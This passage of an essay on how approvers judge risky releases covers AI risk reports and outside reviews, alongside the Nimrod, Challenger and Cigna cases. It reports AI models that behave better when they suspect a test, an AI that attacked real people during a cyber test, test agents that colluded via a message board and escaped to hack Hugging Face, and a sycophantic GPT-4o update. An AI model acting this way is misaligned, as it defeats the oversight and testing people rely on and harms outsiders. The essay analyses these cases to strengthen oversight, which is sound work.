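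METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. The months of uneventful use came after Anthropic released the model, so they show that the release turned out well, but not that Anthropic had good grounds for it. The decision still looks poorly supported by the published reasons.

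Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact sensitive information from it, but did neither. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. METR wants to limit this right to redactions in future. Timing was a bigger weakness, because METR published the review in May, when the model had been in use for months. Under Anthropic's current policy, the two executives approve a Risk Report before it goes to the Board, and outside reviewers receive it within a week of the Board. Their criticism can improve the next decision, but it comes too late for the current one unless Anthropic reopens that decision.

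Anthropic has since found this kind of conclusion harder to support. In its August Risk Report on an unreleased model, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

### What the February report left out

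In August, Anthropic also corrected one of its February ratings. Contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers for use in training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on their platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so nobody was reviewing the traffic.

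When Anthropic used one of its models to search old conversations, the model marked 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" because the February report had not considered these platforms.

Anthropic could identify the mistake it corrected because the earlier report set out what it had considered. But no outside reader in February could have known that the filters were off. Written reasons expose only the assumptions that the writer knows about or a reader can guess, so someone with access still has to look for the rest.

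Redactions also limit what outsiders can check. Anthropic removed one incident from the August report entirely. It had asked an instance of its model Mythos 5 to review part of the report and had given it access to internal messages, documents and code. The model judged the incident to be among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and argued that the company could have published a less detailed version. It also criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. The model spent only 24 minutes on the review and, as the review acknowledged, a Claude model has an obvious conflict of interest in reviewing a report on Claude models, but it had seen material that no outside critic had.

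A developer can't publish everything, since some details would help attackers, but it can let an independent reviewer read the full text and judge whether the missing parts matter. Anthropic now has to disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason, which its April 2026 policy did not require. Outside reviewers must consider whether any redaction affects their disagreements with the report. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, that it had seen no redacted information important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers then have to trust METR, which has less to gain from a favourable answer than the developer does.

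Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one, but had not done so for the August report. In April Anthropic promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but its July policy narrows that promise to at least 200 employees and gives the others a minimally redacted version.

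A reader without special access can still dispute a conclusion if the argument for it is explicit enough. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through the August report's case on misalignment claim by claim. Anthropic had argued in part that its monitoring would probably catch a model behaving dangerously. Mowshowitz replied that its models had gained unintended internet access 141,006 times in testing and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic had noticed only during a later review. He also objected that Anthropic had changed the wording of its risk thresholds. The threshold for new biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The report still moderately reassured Mowshowitz overall, because Anthropic had disclosed so much it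 could have withheld.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

People who have to write an argument that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism of safety cases, which many industries require before a dangerous system goes into use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems she identified and notes that an official inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft had found similar problems. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a related "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and do little to make the system safe. Anthropic's survey shows how the bias can arise without dishonesty. Anthropic reasonably asked five people whether they had misunderstood the question,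 but the other 11 might have misunderstood it too.

Safety engineers disagree about how serious confirmation bias is in safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of it. An engineer replying to Leveson on a mailing list (*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*) saw no systematic bias. He knew of companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment both under safety-case rules and in civil aviation, which certifies equipment differently. That is one person's experience, and the arguments could also be the same if both systems were similarly biased.

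Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost, so the alternatives to a safety case may be no better supported. Leveson made the stronger claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of her paper, calls this a "bold statement". Offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules, so comparing it with safer industries can't show whether safety cases caused the accidents.

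An organisation can reduce the bias by changing when the reasons are written and who writes them. Hartley could decide and record how many omissions would be too many before the tests, much as ISO 14971 requires device manufacturers to set their criteria at the start. The final justification should also be dated before the approval. Reasons that appear afterwards may be accurate, but nobody can tell whether they influenced the decision.

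The trust could also require Moran, or someone else with no stake in the launch, to write the strongest argument for refusing approval, and require Hartley to answer it. The critic would need access to the test data and enough time, since someone who gets the file the evening before will probably write boilerplate. Anthropic tried something similar in October 2025, when it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) alongside an internal review by two named staff members and an independent review by METR.

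If people still disagree at the end, the record should include their objections in their own words. The August report falls short. Its readers learned from the Claude review that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The published review did not identify them, so an outsider who wants to know whether the losing side was right doesn't know whom to ask.

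The approver should have to give reasons for approving as well as for refusing. In many organisations, the person who wants to stop a launch has to write a memo, while the person who allows it only has to sign. An approver who is busy or unsure can then avoid an evening's work by saying yes. If the approver has to fill in the same form either way, approving is no longer the easier choice.

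## What the approver can know

An approver can give careful reasons, answer every objection and still let a dangerous system through, because the fault was never in the file. A simple model helps to separate this problem from the other ways an approval can fail. Four things have to happen for an approval to stop an unacceptable release:

- The evidence shows the fault (with probability *s*).
- The approver notices it (*a*).
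- The approver refuses (*r*).
- The refusal holds, meaning that nobody overrules it or gets around it (*e*).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance of stopping a bad release is *s* × *a* × *r* × *e*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of proposed releases are bad and that the four values are 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. The approval stops 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.189, or 18.9 per cent, of the bad releases, which is well below even the lowest of the four values because the probabilities multiply. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 are bad and the approver stops about 19 of them. The other 81 go ahead, so bad releases fall only from 10 per cent of proposals to 8.1 per cent.

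A company might respond by adding approvers. If three people each have a 70 per cent chance of noticing a visible fault, and they judge independently, at least one of them will notice it 97 per cent of the time. But if all three read the same file, none of them can see the 40 per cent of faults it doesn't show. Even if a hundred approvers noticed every visible fault and always refused, and their refusals always held, the company would stop only 0.6 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 60 per cent, of bad releases. The earlier figure of 96 per cent for two joint approvers assumed that they could miss different things, but people with the same file often miss the same things.

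Li and colleagues prove a stricter version of this for automated monitors. If a good run and a bad run leave exactly the same record, a monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict, and adding more such monitors doesn't help. People can do a little better because they have knowledge from outside the file. A pharmacist who knows the wards, for example, may suspect a fault that the test report omits. In the model, the pharmacist has added new evidence, which raises *s*.

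The four probabilities overlap with the conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024). The conditions are that the overseer has causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the risk and how to reduce it), self-control (the ability to pay attention and carry out a decision) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). Epistemic access depends on both *s* and *a*, because the evidence must show the fault and the approver must take it in. A lack of self-control lowers *a*, because a bored or exhausted person misses things. Intentions matter most for *r*, and causal power matters most for *e*.

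The factors can also affect each other. In the *Don't blame me* experiment, people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than people who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash. The study measured what they felt, so it doesn't prove that they knew less. Still, an executive who expects any refusal to be overruled has little reason to study the test results. An approver's ability to refuse depends mostly on authority and pressure, while *s* and *a* depend on the tests and how people read them.

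### Tests that are too short or too easy

The hospital's test of 1,000 drafts could not rule out that 0.3 per cent of letters would omit an allergy. Frontier developers have the same statistical problem with rare faults, and they also struggle to measure what a model can do at its best.

In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model METR had tested could do, although it occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR could not establish an upper bound and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to find one. The results therefore show only the minimum that the model can do.

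METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. An approver who reads only this reassuring conclusion will miss that it depends on Mythos 5 being a normal step up from its predecessors, the assumption an approver would most want to check about a new model.

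Outside testers also get little time. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access. Its assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with one member of staff. The evidence can be out of date by the time it is published. METR's (2026) summary for Mythos 5.2 contained observations from 23 September but appeared on 9 November, by which time METR had completed another assessment using much more internal information. METR directed readers to that assessment for its broader view.

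### Models that recognise a test

Test results are useful to an approver only if the system behaves in tests as it will in use. Developers run alignment evaluations to check whether a model does what they intend when it could do something else. In 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

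A model that suspects a test may behave no differently. But if it behaves better, the effect on the results can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of tasks when it takes the situation to be real and in 0.1 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs, and never in real use, the developer will measure

0.96 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 2 = 0.176 per cent,

which is less than a tenth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. The developer could look at just the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but in 1,000 runs there would be only 40 of those. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, a true rate of 7 per cent would still be consistent with the result, at the 95 per cent confidence level used for the hospital. Some models may also recognise a test without writing anything about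 it.

Nobody outside Anthropic can replace the invented 0.1 per cent with a real figure. The blogger cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company had offered little or no estimate of how far test awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic had used tools that examine a model's internal workings, and in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated audit it linked test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. That figure is more informative than the 96 per cent, which is how often the model considered that it might be in a test. An approver still needs to know whether those choices made the model look safer than it is.

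Anthropic's August risk report lists two limitations, among others: its models might recognize tests more often than the company believed, and they might have stronger hidden abilities. An approver who accepts a low risk estimate from such a report also accepts these two doubts, which more tests of the same kind would not remove.

An approver can also be tempted to dismiss a bad result because the model believed it was being tested. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers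 advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. An approver who is told that the model knew it was in a test should therefore ask what grounds it had for thinking so.

More realistic tests would help. AISI has built a tool that simulates the conditions in which people would really use a model, but testers have to keep improving the simulation as models get better at spotting small inconsistencies. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argues that testing before release remains necessary but can no longer be the main means of control. It recommends relying more on releasing systems in stages, monitoring them in use and repeatedly renewing their authorisation.

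### The OpenAI model nobody was monitoring

People who underestimate a model may also switch off the safeguard that would have corrected their estimate. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models hacked the systems around the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew where the attack had come from. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July 2026.

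Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated it. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," he said, according to The Next Web. Without monitoring, OpenAI had less chance of learning that it had underestimated the model.

On that account, the main problem was *s*, since the people in charge lacked evidence of the danger. Others think the evidence was there. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had led the research group Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), OpenAI also missed several chances to spot the activity. One came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board.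 Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation, had used the board to cooperate on cheating in the test. About 700 took part in the attack to try to get the test answers.

The two explanations could both be true. People at OpenAI may have had signs of the danger and still underestimated it, because no one had put the signs together for whoever decided on the monitoring. In that case, reviewing the signs they already had more carefully would have helped more than better tests.

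The incident happened during an internal test, so it doesn't show that anyone wrongly approved a public release. But the judgement was similar, because somebody had to estimate what a model could do and use that estimate to decide which safeguards it needed. An approver should ask which safeguards the team left out because it thought the model too weak to need them, and what would happen if the team were wrong.

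### Faults that were visible in the file

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The aircraft had a safety case, which was supposed to identify dangers of this kind. The defence company BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence prepared the safety case, with the company QinetiQ in an independent role, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

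BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the findings reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlap, and the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, H73, was in both. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work properly and they could sign it off.

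BAE Systems had not properly assessed the pipe, so the file didn't show how dangerous it was. But the approver could see from the file, without any engineering knowledge, that much of the analysis was unfinished. According to an article in the London Review of Books, the wing commander who signed off the safety case had failed to check it carefully. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the ministry accepted the work with little review or challenge, and quotes the inquiry's regret that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions".

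The same London Review of Books article describes a butcher whose food safety plan gave physically impossible cooling times for meat and left out the handling of bought-in products, where errors later caused an outbreak. Environmental health officers inspected the business and missed both problems. Anyone who had compared the cooling times with the size of the joints could have caught the first.

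Both cases apply closely to AI because the people who signed judged a whole operation from documents others had written. A system card with a reassuring summary and an unfinished appendix could mislead an approver in the same way.

### 1.2 seconds per refusal

A well-prepared file doesn't help an approver who has no time to open it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Cigna's internal records showed that its doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected roughly 60,000 in one month. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 at a time took ten seconds, according to Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Cigna called ProPublica's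 report "riddled with factual errors", Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report*.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Spending even five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. By ProPublica's figures, the company had set up a process that left doctors too little time to examine the claims, so individual lapses of concentration hardly explain why the claims went unexamined.

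The doctors were denying individual payments rather than approving software, but the case is still relevant to anyone who approves a system that depends on human checks. In the hospital example, M. Hartley accepted the drafting system on the understanding that clinicians would catch about 80 per cent of the missing medication changes. Spending three minutes checking each of the 40,000 letters a year would take 2,000 hours. If the trust's computers show that clinicians sign most letters within five seconds of opening them, the 80 per cent figure from the trial no longer describes what happens on the wards. Hartley could have made monthly reports of those signing times a condition of the approval.

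People who repeatedly approve the same kind of thing also tend to stop examining it, which is known as approval fatigue. AI agents create many occasions for it because they may ask for permission before each command. The share of requests a user approves is a poor measure of the problem. If ten of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful, a careful user who refuses exactly those ten approves 99 per cent, while a user who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100 per cent. Changes in a person's behaviour over time are more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* found that repeat reviewers became more lenient towards code written by agents, though this could partly reflect better code.

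Records of whole-system approvals are just as hard to interpret. If 10 per cent of proposed releases are unacceptable, a perfect approver has a 35 per cent chance of approving ten in a row, because that is the chance that all ten are acceptable. The weak approver in the opening example has an 83 per cent chance. An executive who has never refused a release may be approving without scrutiny or may have seen only sound proposals. To distinguish the two, a board has to find out what the executive read and asked.

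### What carries over from checking outputs

Governments have often treated a human check as the answer to an unreliable algorithm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

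Green found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies asked. An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone to click a button. When people have discretion, they often follow wrong advice and reject good advice. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In some studies, explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer made people trust it more, even when it was wrong. Training and instructions to verify the output reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

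Green also argues that these policies do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they exercised their own discretion. The court upheld a defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that if the program changes no sentences, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change them, the court can't defend its use by saying the sentence would have been the same.

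Other researchers are less pessimistic. Sterz and colleagues call the results on human oversight mixed and cite studies in which operators caught a machine's errors. Accuracy on certain tasks has also improved when a program offers a short list of answers that very likely contains the right one and a person chooses from it. Green himself notes that people can do better if they make a preliminary judgement before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

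For someone who approves whole systems, Green's survey is most useful as evidence about safeguards. It gives approvers good reason to reject the claim that "a human will review every output" unless somebody has measured how well that human does. This conclusion applies fully to system approval because that claim appears in the approver's own file.

Automation bias probably affects approvers too. It leads people to make errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where they follow its advice despite contrary evidence. An approver who sees no failures flagged in automated test results and asks nothing further has made the kind of omission that researchers have found in people who monitor machines.

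The findings about fatigue apply less well to approvers because they decide rarely. Still, METR published summaries of its tests on three successive Mythos models between June and November 2026, and an approver can start to see a fourth file as much like the third. The findings about bad overrides apply least, because an approver who doubts a test result can order another test, while a judge who disagrees with a risk score has to decide that day with the information available.

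Green wants governments to approve the system itself instead of assuming that human checkers work. An agency would have to publish a written justification for using an algorithm and provide evidence that any planned human checks work. It could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would raise *s*, because agencies would have to produce evidence that they now often lack, but it would not guarantee *a*. The Nimrod had institutional approval and a written safety case, and the people responsible for checking it still missed the blank entries.

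### Ways to see more

Independent tests can raise the 60 per cent ceiling if they produce new evidence. If an outside tester finds half of the faults that the developer's tests miss, *s* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the approval in the example stops 25.2 per cent of bad releases instead of 18.9 per cent. If the tester mostly reviews the developer's own scores, the gain will be smaller. For Mythos 5.1, METR ran a few tests itself but depended mainly on Anthropic's information. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The approver should ask what the tester observed directly. QinetiQ's independent role on the Nimrod did little good when it failed to ask the right questions.

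Approvers can also read a random sample of the raw evidence, such as individual test transcripts or entries in a hazard log, before they read the summary. Even a small sample can reveal a common problem. If the wing commander had opened five Nimrod hazards at random, he would have had about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.6^5) of finding at least one still open. An approver who reads 100 transcripts has an 87 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one transcript in 50, but only about a 10 per cent chance if it occurs in one in 1,000. For rare faults, it makes more sense to ask the testers for the worst transcripts they found.

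An organisation can measure *a* by planting errors. Someone adds a known error to the approval file, such as a test score that contradicts the summary, sees whether the approver catches it, and removes it before the decision. This works well for people who check many outputs, as with the 20 doctored letters at the hospital. It is much less informative about one executive, because an approver who caught all five errors planted over two years could still have a true catch rate as low as 55 per cent. If the approver can tell which files contain planted errors, the results are as misleading as those of a model that can detect a test. The organisation should tell staff in advance that it does this, or they may reasonably resent it.

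Limiting caseloads is the obvious remedy for what ProPublica described, and probably the least popular because it costs money. For approvers, the limit should apply to reading time as well as the number of systems, since a limit on the number of approvals alone could encourage staff to bundle several systems into one. If a file takes ten hours to read and the executive has one hour free before the launch, the organisation can postpone the launch, appoint someone with more time, or record that the approver read only the summary. Better working conditions may help the people doing routine checks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving them stimulating work and enough autonomy, since attention fades when a job is dull.

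AI can read material that a busy person has no time to read. When one of Anthropic's models reviewed the August risk report, it had access to internal messages and found omissions that an outside reader could not have known about, so AI assistance can raise both *s* and *a*. How much it adds depends on whether the assistant and the approver miss the same faults. If each notices 70 per cent of the visible faults and their mistakes are unrelated, together they notice 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91 per cent. If they miss exactly the same faults, together they notice only 70 per cent. If the approver relaxes because the assistant has already checked, and catches only one in ten of the faults the assistant missed, the total is 73 per cent.

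An AI assistant may share blind spots with the system it checks, particularly if the same company trained both. Using another company's model is sensible but may not be enough, because Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in models from several developers. AI monitors read what another system does and often its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let these monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still describes such monitors as a core approach to stopping an agent before it causes harm (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

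At the hospital, Hartley could have an assistant check all 1,000 test drafts against the patient records, which no executive would have time to do. The pharmacists should first count the errors in a random sample without seeing the assistant's results. If they find an omitted allergy that the assistant missed, Hartley will know that its clean report on the other drafts is less reliable than it seems.

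## Whether the approver can refuse

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists find an omitted allergy, and M. Hartley concludes that the drafting system should wait for the supplier's automatic check. But if the trust has already told every ward that the system starts on Monday, and the board would find another executive to sign instead, Hartley's conclusion won't protect any patients.

In the four-factor model, an approver who cannot refuse has an *r* of zero, so the approval stops no bad releases. The signature also gives no information about whether a system is good. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed systems are bad. An approver who refuses eight of the bad systems, and wrongly refuses nine of the 90 good ones, approves 83, of which two (2.4 per cent) are bad. If the approver has to sign regardless, 10 per cent of approved systems are bad, the same as with no review. This may be worse than having no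 approval if clinicians trust the signature and check the letters less carefully.

### Where the pressure comes from

Organisations rarely forbid an approver to refuse, but they make refusing difficult. The approver faces the consequences of a refusal at once, while the harm from a bad approval comes later and falls mostly on other people. Once a company has announced a launch date, whoever refuses has to explain the delay to customers and investors. If the approver's boss wants the launch, refusing also means defying the person who decides on their next job. If a competitor is about to release something similar, the approver can easily excuse signing by arguing that the launch adds little extra risk.

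Share ownership adds a more measurable pressure. An executive with $10 million of company shares would gain $500,000 by approving a launch that raises the share price by 5 per cent. If the launch also carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that halves the share price, the expected loss is 0.01 × $5 million, or $50,000. Even an executive who estimates the risk honestly would gain ten times their expected loss, and this calculation omits the harm to people the disaster would injure. Shares can also discourage people from speaking out. Former OpenAI employees have said that the company made them give up the right to criticise it when they left, or risk losing vested shares worth millions. OpenAI dropped those terms in 2024.

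People in a meeting can put pressure on an approver without mentioning money, by shifting the burden of proof. For example, a system might fail once in 100 tests when the organisation will tolerate a failure rate of 1 per cent. With the same kind of 95 per cent bounds as in the hospital example, the true rate could be as low as 0.05 per cent or as high as 4.7 per cent, so the developer can't show that it is below 1 per cent and a critic can't show that it is above. On this evidence, the approver should refuse if the developer has to show that the system is safe, but the launch goes ahead if the critic has to show that it is unsafe.

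### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, took testimony from most of the people involved in the decision to launch.

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the space shuttle's booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Rubber stiffens in the cold and fills a gap more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared this to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. After the coldest launch before Challenger's, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), engineers found jet-black soot between them, which meant gas had got past the first ring. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

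NASA already had signed approvals. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, had certified the boosters in writing on 9 January. There was nothing about the O-rings in his certificate or the rest of the readiness paperwork, which was several inches thick. Yet in 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had imposed a launch constraint because of O-ring damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

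On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers heard the forecast and objected to launching. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, asked them to recommend a minimum temperature and insisted that engineers, not programme managers, should decide. A teleconference of 34 people at three sites began at 8:45 that evening. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Mulloy asked Kilminster for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

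At that point Thiokol had refused, and its refusal would probably have stopped the launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

NASA's managers then objected that the evidence about temperature was inconclusive, because a launch at 75°F had also let soot past a ring. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule the night before a launch, and that under it NASA might have to wait until April. But by McDonald's account to the Presidential Commission, another NASA manager on the call expected warm enough mornings by Thursday, two days after the planned launch. McDonald also suggested waiting until the afternoon, when the forecast was 48 to 50°F, but NASA had already rejected that because of conditions at an overseas emergency landing site.

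Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol stayed off the line for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund and Kilminster, decided to recommend the launch, although according to Boisjoly no engineer had spoken in favour of it.

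Lund explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its rockets were ready, but that this time he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the rocket would not work. They could not prove it, and Boisjoly had admitted during the call that he could not quantify his concern. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that even a proof that the cold would make every seal fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

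### What Kilminster's signature accomplished

When Thiokol came back on the line at about 11 pm, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald expected to have to sign it, as the senior Thiokol person in Florida, and told Mulloy he wouldn't. Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it before midnight.

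McDonald's refusal did not delay the launch, because somebody else could sign. He denied that Kilminster had overruled him, saying he had chosen not to sign because the decision belonged to the engineers who had the data. While he waited for the fax, he gave the NASA managers three reasons to cancel: the cold seals, the ice on the launch pad, and a storm that was keeping the booster recovery ships out of the area. They told him these were not his problems, but they would pass his concerns on. He assumed they reported all three to their superiors.

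The signature met Hardy's condition that the contractor agree. It also made the dispute look settled to people who had not been on the call. At about 5 the next morning, William Lucas, the director of Marshall, learned that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and then settled it. When the chairman later asked why he had not told the officials in charge of the launch, Lucas answered that he had seen a document signed by Kilminster. Those officials never heard about the objection, and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about it.

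The fax contained no new test results. It summarised arguments on both sides but named no minimum temperature, according to McDonald's notes, which the Presidential Commission published. A reader could not learn from it that a few hours earlier Thiokol had recommended against launching, or that its engineers still objected. It did record who had signed off, so investigators knew whom to ask about the reversal. McDonald's refusal may have been most useful afterwards, when he could contradict the official story without defending a signature of his own. According to a broadcast transcript published by the US public broadcaster GPB, he raised his hand at a closed hearing when a NASA official glossed over the engineers' opposition, and told the commission that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F.

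The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol had a veto in practice, but its business depended on the organisation it would have had to stop.

A less famous exchange on the morning of the launch shows how a refusal can be misunderstood. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. Its division president, Rocco Petrone, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. One of them instead told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's managers took this as a reservation and went ahead. The ice did not cause the accident, and the commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, though it also criticised NASA for seeming to demand proof of danger. An approval form could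 prevent this confusion by offering only yes and no and counting anything else as no.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a much less deadly case in which people sensed a problem but could not stop a release. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

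Several changes that had each looked helpful alone probably combined to cause this. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small share of users who got the new version with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who try each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it.

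OpenAI chose to rely on good numbers despite unease about the update, and released it on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it knew the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" but did not name the person who made the decision.

As at Thiokol, the people closest to the product could not quantify their worry, while those in favour of going ahead had data. The testers' warning was far vaguer than Boisjoly's, so the decision was easier to defend. Still, OpenAI's rules at the time gave such a warning little force. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI tested for faults such as deception mainly to track its progress.

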